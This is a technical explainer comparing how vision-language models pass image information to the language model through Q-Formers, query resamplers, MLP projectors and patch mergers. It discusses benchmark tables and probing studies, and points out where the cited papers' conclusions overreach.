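In BLIP-2's basic form, the Q-Former doesn't receive the user's question, so its queries extract the same 32 vectors from an image whatever the user asks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2 for visual question answering, they also gave the question to the Q-Former. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) made this standard and trained the Q-Former on instructions for many tasks.

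InstructBLIP starts from a trained BLIP-2 and updates only the Q-Former. The instruction enters the Q-Former alongside the queries, and the two interact through self-attention. The queries then gather information from the patches by cross-attention, as in BLIP-2. The language model receives the resulting visual tokens and the instruction.

InstructBLIP's queries can weight the same patches differently for each instruction, so anyone studying its tokens has to record the instruction as well as the image.

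Dai and colleagues tested the design by withholding the instruction from the Q-Former during instruction tuning. These are some of their results on datasets that the model did not train on:

| Benchmark | FlanT5-XL, with instruction | FlanT5-XL, without | Vicuna-7B, with instruction | Vicuna-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 48.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| ScienceQA | 70.4 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
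| VizWiz | 32.7 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
| iVQA (video) | 53.1 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

Scores fell on every benchmark. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the instruction's role in guiding the queries to informative regions, which they say matters most for reasoning about space and time. The results only partly fit this explanation. The largest drop with Vicuna is on video questions, but the largest with FlanT5 is on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people.

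Because the queries attend to the instruction, its words can end up in the visual tokens directly. The scores also can't separate this effect from better selection of image regions. For datasets with text in the images, Dai and colleagues added words from a text-recognition system to the instruction. If a visual token from InstructBLIP resembles the word "exit", it may have come from a sign in the photograph, the user's question or the text-recognition system.

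### Qwen-VL

The first Qwen-VL (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has a much simpler connector, a single cross-attention layer with 256 learned queries and about 80 million parameters. The layer starts from random weights and is trained only on the error in predicting text. Its 256 outputs enter the language model's sequence between two markers for the start and end of the image.

In the first stage of training, each 224 by 224 pixel image produces 256 patch embeddings. The connector has 256 queries, so it doesn't reduce the number of tokens, but its output tokens still don't correspond to individual patches. Later stages use 448 by 448 pixel images with 1,024 patches, so the connector reduces the number of tokens fourfold, as a 2 by 2 patch merger would.

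Bai and colleagues chose 256 queries after comparing training losses for different numbers of queries over about 5,000 steps with the smaller images. Fewer queries gave a lower loss in the first 50 steps, but later the loss fell more slowly with very small or very large numbers. They also chose 256 because they expected a smaller number to lose too much information from larger images.

To limit the loss of positional detail, Qwen-VL uses two-dimensional position encodings in the queries and keys of its cross-attention. These encodings affect the weights but not the values being averaged, so position can still influence a token's content through the weights. Suppose a query in the toy example gives both bottom patches a score of 1.39 based only on their position. The query's output is (0.1, 0.8) when the dog is in the top left and (0.4, 0.5) when the dog is in the bottom right. A trained query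 in Qwen-VL could likewise favour one part of the image, although the design doesn't force it to.

From the second stage on, the training text also includes the coordinates of boxes around objects, written as ordinary numbers. The language model can predict these only if the visual tokens contain fairly precise positions, so training favors queries that preserve locations. Qwen-VL scored 89.4% on RefCOCO, a test of locating the object that a phrase describes, so tokens that don't correspond to individual patches can still contain information about where things are.

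### Idefics2

Hugging Face's Idefics2 returns to 64 latents but places them in the text sequence. In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) based this choice on a direct comparison with Flamingo's arrangement. With the image encoder and language model frozen, Flamingo-style cross-attention layers inside the language model averaged 66.7 over four benchmarks, and a resampler that put its tokens in the sequence averaged 60.3. When they also adapted both networks with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to existing weights, the sequence arrangement did better, scoring 69.5 against 67.3 for cross-attention, even though the cross-attention version had more parameters.

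In the connector, a two-layer MLP first converts each patch embedding to the language model's width, and a three-layer resampler then combines the results into 64 tokens. Adding the MLP raised the average score from 69.6 to 71.4. The final tokens still don't correspond to individual patches, because the resampler mixes the patches after the MLP.

The resampler's depth seems to matter little. Resamplers with 1, 3 and 12 layers scored 69.3, 68.6 and 69.0, and Laurençon and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They chose three layers as a precaution. Doubling the latents from 64 to 128 didn't help either (71.7 and 71.2, respectively). These tests used short training runs of 6,000 steps, and two of the four benchmarks, captioning and general questions, may not need much fine detail.

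Idefics2 can also split an image into four crops and process them together with the whole picture, which gives 5 × 64 = 320 tokens. A token from a crop still can't be traced to a patch, but it can be traced to a quarter of the image. The extra tokens raised accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, from 70.4% to 73.0%, and the score on questions about scanned documents from 67.3 to 74.0.

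Many later models went back to projectors, which scored higher than resamplers in comparisons such as that of Fang and colleagues. The resamplers themselves differ in several ways that affect what their tokens can contain:

| Model | Learned queries | Depth | Position encoding added by the connector | Losses that train the connector | Where the tokens enter the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
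| Flamingo | 64 | 6 layers | time only | text prediction | keys and values of gated cross-attention layers |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 12 blocks, 6 with cross-attention | none for patches | contrastive, matching and captioning, then text prediction | in the sequence, before the text |
| InstructBLIP | 32, combined with the instruction | as in BLIP-2 | none for patches | as in BLIP-2, then answers to instructions | in the sequence, with the instruction |
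| Qwen-VL | 256 | 1 layer | two-dimensional, in queries and keys | text prediction | in the sequence, between two markers |
| Idefics2 | 64 | 3 layers, after an MLP | none for patches | text prediction | in the sequence, among the text |

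## How much image information survives each connector?

### Counting numbers in and out

The simplest comparison is between how many numbers enter a connector and how many leave it. In the table below, the BLIP-2 sizes come from the BLIP-2 paper (Li et al.), and the others come from *Lost in Embeddings* (Li et al., a different team).

| Model | Connector | Numbers in | Numbers out | Out relative to in |
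|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP projector | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 | 400% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | patch merger | 576 × 1,280 = 737,280 | 144 × 3,584 = 516,096 | 70% |
| Idefics2 | query resampler | 576 × 1,152 = 663,552 | 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 | 40% |
| BLIP-2 | query resampler | 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 | 32 × 768 = 24,576 | 9% |

The BLIP-2 row leaves out the linear layer that widens the 32 vectors for the language model. This layer adds no information, and neither does the extra width of LLaVA's tokens.

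A connector with a percentage below 100% cannot preserve every possible input exactly, but as with the patch merger, the loss on real images may be much smaller. The percentage also varies with the language model's width, from 40% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 160% in the 72-billion-parameter version.

Even BLIP-2's 9% is 24,576 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 49 kilobytes, which is usually more than a JPEG of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The tokens' contents therefore depend much more on what the connector learned to keep than on how many numbers it outputs.

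### Three meanings of loss

Suppose a photograph shows a number 42 bus and a vision-language model gets the number wrong. There are three ways the connector could be involved:

- **The number is unrecoverable.** The tokens would have been the same for a number 47 bus, so no later network could tell the two apart.
- **The number is recoverable but rearranged.** The tokens for the two buses differ, but the difference is in a new form, perhaps spread over many tokens or along a direction that has become very short. A network trained for the purpose could still read the number.
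- **The number is present but unused.** Even a simple classifier could read it from the tokens, but the language model doesn't use it in its answer.

Only the first is a loss of information in Shannon's sense. The other two concern what a particular model can do with the tokens, which Xu and colleagues measure as usable information.

It is hard to show that a connector has permanently lost image information. If a decoder can read a bus number from the visual tokens, the number is there, but if it fails, the number may be missing or the decoder may be too weak or badly trained.

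### Do similar images stay similar?

The first test in *Lost in Embeddings* checks whether a connector changes which images are close to each other. Li and colleagues average all the patch embeddings of an image into one vector and find the k images in the dataset with the nearest averages. They then do the same with the visual tokens. The overlap ratio for image x is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

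R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

The overlap ratio is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that stay the same after the connector. On three collections of photographs, with k set to 10, 50 and 100, the average ratio was between 0.45 and 0.62 for LLaVA and Idefics2, and between 0.08 and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL. The 40–60% divergence given in the paper's abstract therefore doesn't cover Qwen2.5-VL, where the figure is closer to 90%.

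Some overlap happens by chance. In the smallest collection, which has 1,131 photographs, two unrelated rankings would share about 9% of their neighbours at k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL's overlap on that collection, at the same k, was about 15%.

A connector can lower the overlap ratio without losing any information. If three images lie at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), A's nearest neighbour is B. Multiplying the first coordinate by three moves B to (3, 0), so A's nearest neighbour becomes C. A's overlap for k = 1 is then zero, but dividing the first coordinate by three recovers the original points exactly. An MLP projector can stretch some directions in the same way.

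Averaging also removes the image's spatial arrangement, so the ratio can't show whether a connector keeps positions. The ratio also depends on how the vectors are compared. For LLaVA with k = 10, Li and colleagues got 0.55 with averaged vectors, 0.49 with all 576 vectors kept separate, and 0.38 with normalised vectors compared by inner product. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between LLaVA and Idefics2, though they call them minimal.

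### Finding birds of the same species

To see whether the new neighbours were worse, Li and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph they looked for others of the same species among its nearest neighbours, before and after the connector. The table gives recall at five, the percentage of photographs with a match among the five nearest, for two ways of comparing vectors:

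| Model | Straight-line distance, before | Straight-line distance, after | Inner product, before | Inner product, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.82 | 17.22 | 24.78 | 20.49 |
| Idefics2 | 30.81 | 25.28 | 30.98 | 25.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.74 | 26.44 | 24.23 | 26.70 |

With straight-line distance, recall fell by about a fifth for LLaVA and by a similar proportion for Idefics2, but more than doubled for Qwen2.5-VL, the model that kept the fewest neighbours. The paper's text gives 41.4% for LLaVA, which doesn't match its own table.

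The patch merger receives only the patch embeddings, so it can't have added information about the birds and must have put existing information into a form that suited the search. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. The inner-product results suggest a smaller change, because by that measure Qwen2.5-VL's patch embeddings were already almost as good as its tokens. Most of the apparent gain arose because straight-line distance is a poor way to compare the patch embeddings.

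Within each model, photographs that kept more of their neighbours also had slightly better retrieval after the connector, with a rank correlation of 0.11 for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 for Idefics2. But the correlations with retrieval before the connector were nearly as high (0.08, 0.10 and 0.23). The connector can't have affected those searches, so much of the relationship probably comes from the photographs themselves. For example, a very distinctive bird may be easy to match and also have stable neighbours.

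Li and colleagues also looked for the rotation that best aligned the averaged vectors from before and after the connector. The remaining error was 16.6 for LLaVA, 4.9 for Idefics2 and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA therefore had by far the worst alignment, even though it kept the most neighbours. Such errors grow with the length of the vectors, which may explain why the two measures disagree, so they are not a good basis for ranking connectors.

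### Can a network reconstruct the patch embeddings?

The second test is a more direct attempt to find unrecoverable loss. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a reconstruction network f that takes the list of visual tokens h and predicts the original patch embeddings. The loss for patch i is the squared distance between the embedding zᵢ and its prediction:

Lᵢ = ‖zᵢ − f(h)ᵢ‖²

The prediction is always a grid of patches, so the test can show where in the image the loss occurs even for Idefics2, whose tokens don't correspond to patches. Li and colleagues trained the networks on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and measured the average loss on five datasets:

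| Dataset | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| Flickr30k | 0.097 | 0.854 | 1.069 |
| VizWiz | 0.115 | 0.907 | 1.069 |
| SeedBench | 0.106 | 0.872 | 1.069 |
| FoodieQA | 0.113 | 0.918 | 1.069 |

It is tempting to conclude that the MLP projector keeps nearly everything, the resampler loses most of it and the patch merger loses all of it. The normalisation gives a reason for doubt. Li and colleagues normalised the embeddings using the dataset's mean and standard deviation. If each number z then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a network whose output c is unrelated to z has an average squared error of

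E[(z − c)²] = Var(z) + E[c²] = 1 + E[c²]

Always predicting the average (c = 0) would therefore give a loss of 1. On COCO, the reconstruction recovers about 91% of the variance for LLaVA and about 20% for Idefics2. For Qwen2.5-VL, it does slightly worse than a constant guess. The Qwen2.5-VL loss is also the same to three decimal places on five very different datasets, as it would be if the network's output were unrelated to the image and E[c²] were always 0.069.

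The patch merger's narrowing can't easily explain a reconstruction loss of 1.069. If the 5,120 numbers in a joined vector were uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear map that kept 3,584 dimensions would lose 30% of the variance, giving a loss of about 0.3. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real loss should be lower. Most likely, the reconstruction network didn't learn its task. The same calculation for Idefics2 gives a loss of 0.6, not far below the measured 0.8, although the loss for real patches should again be lower.

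The reconstruction networks also differ between models. LLaVA's is a three-layer MLP with 27 million parameters, and it processes each token separately because token i always comes from patch i. Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL have fewer tokens than patches, so Li and colleagues used 16-layer transformers with about 840 million parameters, which have to learn to distribute the tokens' content over the grid.

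Li and colleagues tried a 40-million-parameter transformer as the reconstruction network on LLaVA's tokens too. Its loss was about 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for the MLP reconstruction network. The tokens were the same, so the whole difference came from the reconstruction network, and LLaVA's losses can't be compared with those for the other two models. The 0.05 is also only about half the loss that the main results give for LLaVA on the same datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate information lost in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

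The one fairly firm result is that a small MLP can recover most of the content of LLaVA's patch embeddings from its tokens, as we would expect from the argument about full-rank matrices. For Idefics2, the reconstruction loss of 0.8 could mean that much of the information is unrecoverable, or that less is unrecoverable and the reconstruction is weak. For Qwen2.5-VL, the test gives no information about the connector.

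Li and colleagues also tried to rebuild the pixels with an image generator. The reconstruction error was 0.213 from LLaVA's patch embeddings and 0.244 from its visual tokens, and both sets of reconstructions preserved outlines about equally well. Li and colleagues describe this experiment as inconclusive.

### Reconstruction loss and wrong answers

A connector could lose a lot of image information without harm if nobody asks about what it loses, so Li and colleagues compared reconstruction loss with model performance. LLaVA had the lowest loss and wrote the best captions by CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. It scored 81 on COCO, compared with 54 for Idefics2 and 13 for Qwen2.5-VL. But the three models differ in almost everything, and Li and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL is particularly sensitive to prompt wording. Its score of 13 probably reflects the style of its captions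 more than the effect of its patch merger.

Comparisons between images within one model are more useful. For Idefics2 on COCO, the quarter of images with the lowest loss had an average caption score of 66, and the quarter with the highest loss had 41. For LLaVA, the scores were 87 and 74. The rank correlation between loss and score was weak for Idefics2 (about −0.2) and LLaVA (about −0.1), and absent for Qwen2.5-VL. A crowded scene may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, so these correlations don't establish that the connector caused the poor captions.

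The test on VizWiz deals with part of this problem. Each question comes with a mask marking the region of the photograph that contains the answer, so Li and colleagues could separate the loss in answer-relevant patches from the loss elsewhere. For LLaVA, higher loss in the relevant patches went with more wrong answers, while higher loss in the other patches went with slightly more right ones. If crowded photographs were the whole explanation, higher loss should have gone with more wrong answers in both sets of patches, as it did for Idefics2. Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear relationship.

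In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a photograph, which is 8, and answered "18". Patches containing the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss. However, all the correlations on VizWiz are between −0.2 and 0.2, so the loss in a region poorly predicts whether a particular answer will be right, although the abstract states that areas of high loss "reliably predict" where models struggle. Small print may also be difficult for both the reconstruction network and the language model, even when the connector has preserved it.

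### Probing the Q-Former for position

A probe asks a narrower question than reconstruction does. It is a small classifier that tries to predict one property, such as an object's position, from a model's internal vectors. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Space*, probed the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. They joined the output vectors of all the queries into one long vector and trained a single linear layer on three tasks:

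1. In RefCOCOg, the probe predicts the coordinates of a box around the object that a phrase describes.
2. In VSR, it decides whether a sentence about the spatial relationship between two objects is true.
3. In Region Cell Matching, it decides whether a described object is in a given cell of a 3 by 3 grid, such as the top left.

They did this once with the Q-Former frozen and once while training it along with the probe. These are the test scores:

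| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg | 30.3 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 69.3 | – |
| VSR | 65.0 | 80.5 | 55.7 | 77.0 | 50 |
| Region Cell Matching | 69.5 | 81.4 | 63.1 | 80.9 | 50 |

The frozen Q-Formers did badly even at saying which ninth of the picture an object is in, where people score 92%. With training, they did better on the first two tasks than ViLT, a model of similar size that works with patches directly, and slightly worse on the third. (ViLT scored 68.9, 71.5 and 83.3.)

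Training the Q-Former can change what its queries extract from the patch embeddings. The trained results therefore show that the encoder's output contained the positions and that the Q-Former's output can hold them, but not that the frozen Q-Former's output already did. Pantazopoulos and colleagues conclude that the architecture isn't necessarily a bottleneck and that the problem comes from the usual training objectives, because none of them requires the location of objects.

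A four-layer probe tested whether the position was present in a form that a linear layer can't read. It raised the RefCOCOg score to only 34.5 for both models. Probing earlier layers of the Q-Former didn't help either, so the Q-Former doesn't seem to extract positions and then discard them. A deeper probe or more data might have done better, so it is safest to call the positions "not easily recoverable" rather than absent.

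The frozen BLIP-2 Q-Former keeps some kinds of image information better than others. It scored higher on categories of large objects and lower on categories whose objects tend to be far from the centre of the image. On sentences about direction, such as whether one thing is heading toward or away from another, it scored 42%, compared with 75% after training. Pantazopoulos and colleagues take this to mean that the queries summarise the most central objects in an image.

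In these experiments, the Q-Former received the phrase or sentence together with the image. The phrase should have made the task easier, since the queries could look for the object it named, and this makes the low scores more notable. But the scores don't directly measure the tokens that BLIP-2's language model uses, because the Q-Former normally produces those without any text and after a further training stage that the probed version hadn't gone through.

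The results also don't apply to every query resampler. Pantazopoulos and colleagues left out Flamingo's and Qwen-VL's resamplers because neither combines the image with text. Qwen-VL locates described objects accurately, which shows that its tokens contain position information that the frozen Q-Formers' outputs apparently lack.

### Where an MLP projector keeps position

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) tested whether the same probe could easily recover positions from an MLP projector's tokens. They used LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, which has a patch merger. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict a token's row and column in the grid from its vector alone.

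Positions were readable in the early layers of both image encoders but had largely disappeared by the last ones. After the connector, only the four corners of the image still gave a strong signal. Inside the language model, accuracy rose quickly, peaking at layer 12 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and layer 7 of InternVL3.5. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the language model reconstructs the grid's rows from the order of the tokens, with the corners as anchors.

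They confirmed the importance of order by shuffling all the visual tokens of an image before the language model received them. The table gives the accuracy for drawing a box around a named object and for listing the objects in the image:

| Model | Locating, normal order | Locating, shuffled | Listing, normal order | Listing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35.3 | 1.9 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
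| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.0 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 72.6 | 4.7 | 83.3 | 81.2 |

With the visual tokens shuffled, the models recognised objects about as well as before but could not locate them. Shuffling leaves every vector unchanged, so any position information left in the vectors was not enough to locate anything.

A low score on a position probe would be harmless for an MLP projector like LLaVA's but serious for a query resampler like BLIP-2's. With an MLP projector, the order of the tokens supplies their position even when a probe can read almost none from the vectors. Token order doesn't supply position in a query resampler, so any position information missing from the vectors is lost.

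### Order in time

Video models show a similar contrast. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell whether a short clip is playing forwards or backwards, which people get right 89% of the time. They froze a video encoder and connected it to a language model through either a Q-Former or an MLP that pools patches within each time step but keeps the time steps in order. The MLP version was 92.0% accurate with 256 visual tokens and 95.1% with 1,024. The Q-Former version stayed close to 50% with both token counts. An MLP version that also pooled over time was 78.8% accurate with 256 tokens.

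Han and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former severely disrupts information about time, but their own probe of the encoder suggests a narrower conclusion. The probe uses one learned query to gather information from all the video features by cross-attention, followed by a small classifier, so it is in effect a query resampler with a single query. It was 81.1% accurate with the same encoder, which shows that cross-attention from a learned query can extract the direction of time when the training signal is direct. The Q-Former had to learn from the language model's errors on text, and a connector that never learned to extract the direction would score the same as one that couldn't.

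### When the information is there but the model doesn't use it

A linear probe's accuracy can differ from the language model's accuracy on the same tokens. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also tested the complete InstructBLIP model on the spatial tasks. On Region Cell Matching it scored 51%, about chance, while the linear probe on the Q-Former's output scored 63%. The output therefore contained some information about position that the model didn't use, perhaps because InstructBLIP's training included no similar task. On VSR the complete model scored 61% and the probe 56%, so a linear probe can also underestimate what a language model can extract.

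*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares linear probes at the encoder, the connector and the layers of the language model. The paper explains that a concept no linear probe can read from the visual tokens may become linearly readable at the final text position, because the layers in between are nonlinear. It has to be linearly readable there to affect the answer, since only the output matrix remains.

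LLaVA-1.5 also leaves image information unused, even though it uses an MLP projector. In the ImageNet test by Zhang and colleagues, a linear classifier identified objects far more accurately than the model's own answers. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) finds that objects' positions become readable in the language model before its answer about a spatial relation emerges, yet the model can still get the relation wrong. Removing the tokens that cover an object ruined the model's ability to locate it, but its answers about relations stayed largely intact until the surrounding tokens were removed too. A model can therefore answer a spatial question without the exact position information that a probe measures.

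## Which connector gives better results at the same number of tokens?

Developers mostly choose a connector by how well the finished model answers questions. Published scores rarely isolate the connector's effect, because models with different connectors usually differ in many other ways.

### Why comparing finished models doesn't work

The table shows three models from 2023, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) lists the models' scores on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general image understanding. The amounts of training data come from *TokenPacker* (Li and colleagues).

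| Model | Connector | Image encoder | Image side (pixels) | Visual tokens | Training examples | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 224 | 32 | 130 million | 36.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | query resampler | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 448 | 256 | 1.45 billion | 60.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MLP projector | CLIP ViT-L | 336 | 576 | 1.2 million | 64.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 has the best score and by far the least training data. According to Fang and colleagues, the LLaVA models showed that a simple projector could match or beat resamplers trained on far more data, and many later models adopted simple projectors. But LLaVA-1.5 also has the most visual tokens, and no two of these models share an encoder, an image size or a training set. The last stage of training can also matter more than the difference between connectors. Qwen-VL scored only 38.2 until its developers tuned it for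 conversation, without changing the connector.

Image resolution and the number of tokens often change together, but each has its own effect. In *MM1.5* (2024), scores on images that contain text improved with more tokens at the same resolution, and also with higher resolution at the same number of tokens. A fair comparison of connectors therefore has to hold both constant.

LLaVA's plain projector always returns one token per patch, so it can't match a resampler's token count at most budgets. Controlled comparisons are therefore mostly between resamplers and connectors that average or merge neighbouring patches. They test whether results are better when each token draws on one neighbourhood or on the whole image.

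### Honeybee and MM1 disagree

Cha and colleagues compared connectors with the same encoder (CLIP, with 256 patches per image) and the same language model. Their own connector, the C-Abstractor, passes the grid of patch embeddings through convolutional layers, averages it down to a smaller grid and applies more convolutions. Each token thus draws mainly on one part of the image. These are the average scores on six tests of spatial understanding:

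| Connector | 144 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear projector | not possible | 52.6 |
| Query resampler | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| C-Abstractor | 53.5 | 56.3 |

With 256 tokens, the resampler had as many queries as patches, so it didn't have to reduce the number of tokens, but it still scored 7 points below the linear projector. The difference was largest on the MME benchmark's questions about position, where the resampler scored 73 out of 200 and the linear projector 140. But the resampler did better on MMBench's questions about physical relations (79.2 against 70.8).

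Cha and colleagues attribute the low average to the resampler drawing on only a few regions of the image. In their example, its attention is mostly on a man and largely misses the meals, the cups and the people in the background. This is a single image, and the training runs were short. The six tests are also the kind on which losing the layout of an image should lower scores the most.

A few months later, *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues at Apple, 2024) found instead that the type of connector had little effect. It compared average pooling, attention pooling with learned queries, and the C-Abstractor, each with 64 and 144 tokens and at two image resolutions. More tokens and higher resolution both improved the results. After instruction tuning, all three connectors scored about the same with 144 tokens at the higher resolution.

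The two results can be reconciled. McKinzie and colleagues averaged scores over eight benchmarks, three for captioning and five for question answering. A connector that loses position information can still support a good caption, so this average could hide the weakness that Cha and colleagues measured. The *MM1* models were also trained on much more data, including over two billion captioned images, which may have given the learned queries enough training to catch up.

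### With little training data

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*, tried to settle the disagreement by sorting the questions from three benchmarks into three groups. Coarse questions concern the whole image, such as its style or scene. Fine-grained ones concern details, such as text or the location of an object, and the third group requires reasoning. All their models followed LLaVA-1.5's training recipe, with images of up to 448 by 448 pixels. These are the scores for each group at that size:

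| Connector | Tokens | Coarse | Fine-grained | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP | 1,024 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 60.4 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 73.1 | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 69.6 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

At this resolution, the choice of compression method affected scores far more than whether the connector reduced the number of tokens, which is the contrast Lin and colleagues use to present their results. Average pooling removed six sevenths of the tokens and lost 1.3 points on fine-grained questions, while a Q-Former with the same 144 tokens scored 12 points lower than pooling. At 336 by 336 pixels, pooling lost more, scoring 59.4 against 66.4 for the MLP. *DeCo*, a paper from the same year, also favours simple pooling over a Q-Former.

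However, the Q-Former may not have finished learning. Its training loss fell more slowly than that of the other connectors. With 224 by 224 pixel images, increasing its queries from 64 to 144 lowered its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 35.8% to 28.4%. Extra queries can't reduce what a connector can pass on, since the language model could ignore them, so the drop must come from training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they used only 1.23 million examples, about a hundredth of what InstructBLIP's Q-Former had.

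In *TokenPacker*, Li and colleagues used the same small training set but tested a resampler modelled on Qwen-VL's, which is much simpler than a Q-Former. They averaged six benchmarks:

| Connector | 576 tokens | 144 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP projector | 62.0 | – | – |
| Average pooling | – | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| Patch merger | – | 60.8 | 59.7 |
| Query resampler | – | 60.4 | 60.1 |

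Here the resampler scores slightly below the patch merger with 144 tokens and slightly above it with 64. The lead at 64 tokens depends on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. The resampler scored 53.0 there and the patch merger 47.4. On the other five benchmarks, the merger's average is about half a point higher. None of the six mainly tests reading text. Still, the result suggests that the Q-Former did much worse in Lin and colleagues' test more because a complicated network was trained on a million examples than because of a problem with learned queries in general.

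The two connectors are about equally fast when they produce the same number of visual tokens. With 144 visual tokens, the language model generated 24.8 tokens per second with the resampler and 25.2 with the merger, compared with 4.9 for the full 576-token MLP.

### Text reading and the move from Idefics2 to Idefics3

Hugging Face's Idefics2 used a resampler with 64 tokens per image. For its successor, Idefics3, Laurençon and colleagues replaced the resampler with a patch merger because they considered 64 tokens too few for reading text. Idefics3 cuts an image into tiles of 364 by 364 pixels. Each tile has a grid of 26 by 26 patches, which the merger reduces to 13 by 13, or 169 tokens. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, Idefics2 scored 74.0 and Idefics3 scored 87.7.

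The improvement can't be credited to the merger alone, because Idefics3 also has a newer language model and uses many more tokens. A page cut into five rows of four tiles, plus a reduced copy of the whole page, takes up 21 × 169 = 3,549 tokens, while Idefics2 used at most 320. Laurençon and colleagues also built a new training set of 9.5 million questions about documents. When they trained a much smaller model on a fraction of that set, its DocVQA score rose from 60.1 to 71.4 with the same connector. On TextVQA, where the text appears in ordinary photographs, Idefics3 gained only 1.9 points over Idefics2.

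Laurençon and colleagues found that 128 tokens were no better than 64 in short pretraining runs of Idefics2, but they report that a benefit for reading text appeared after fine-tuning, when the model was also splitting images into crops. Short pretraining tests can therefore miss a weakness that matters in the finished model.

How much the token budget matters depends heavily on the task. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, varied the budget from 1 to 576 tokens using one type of connector. For visual reasoning, they fitted the error as

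error = (A / N^0.077) × (B / T^0.015) + D

where N is the size of the language model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and A, B and D are constants. Halving the tokens raises the first part of the error by about 1%, while halving the language model raises it by about 5%. With a fixed amount of computation, the best choice was thus a large language model with very few visual tokens, sometimes only one. For reading text, it was best to keep as many tokens as possible. A benchmark average with few text questions will make most connectors look alike.

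Alibaba also dropped its resampler in 2024, replacing the 256 learned queries of the first Qwen-VL with a patch merger in Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's encoder accepts images at their original size, so larger, more detailed images get more tokens. The merger produces the same 256 tokens for an image of 448 by 448 pixels, but 1,600 for one of 1,120 by 1,120. As with Idefics3, much else changed between the two models, so comparing their scores doesn't show what the merger contributed.

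### A controlled test in 2026

In *LLaVA-UHD v4* (May 2026), Fang and colleagues compared the connectors more directly. They trained models with a query resampler and with a patch merger, which they call an MLP connector. Both versions had the same image encoder (SigLIP 2), language model (Qwen3), training data and recipe, and the same number of visual tokens. Both received large images as separately encoded slices plus a small copy of the whole image.

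Fang and colleagues tested two levels of compression. At 4×, the merger joins blocks of 2 by 2 patches, and at 16× it joins blocks of 4 by 4. The resampler has as many queries as the merger has output tokens. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, which cover general questions, mathematics, diagrams and text, and the separate scores on OCRBench, which tests text reading:

| Compression | Training examples | Resampler, average | Merger, average | Merger's lead | Resampler, OCRBench | Merger, OCRBench | Merger's lead |
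|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4 million | 67.3 | 70.6 | 3.3 | 73.9 | 82.0 | 8.1 |
| 4× | 8 million | 66.6 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 14.9 |
| 16× | 4 million | 67.5 | 68.2 | 0.7 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| 16× | 8 million | 69.4 | 70.6 | 1.2 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 0.8 |
| 16× | 16 million | 72.1 | 72.5 | 0.4 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 2.0 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different averages for the same comparison, but only the appendix figures match the individual benchmark scores and the leads that Fang and colleagues describe.

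The merger has the higher average in every row. At 4× compression, it leads on all eight benchmarks with both amounts of data. At 16× compression with 16 million examples, it leads on four benchmarks, ties on three and loses on HallusionBench (51.5 against 54.3), which tests whether a model is misled by illusions or by its own expectations. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so an average lead of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

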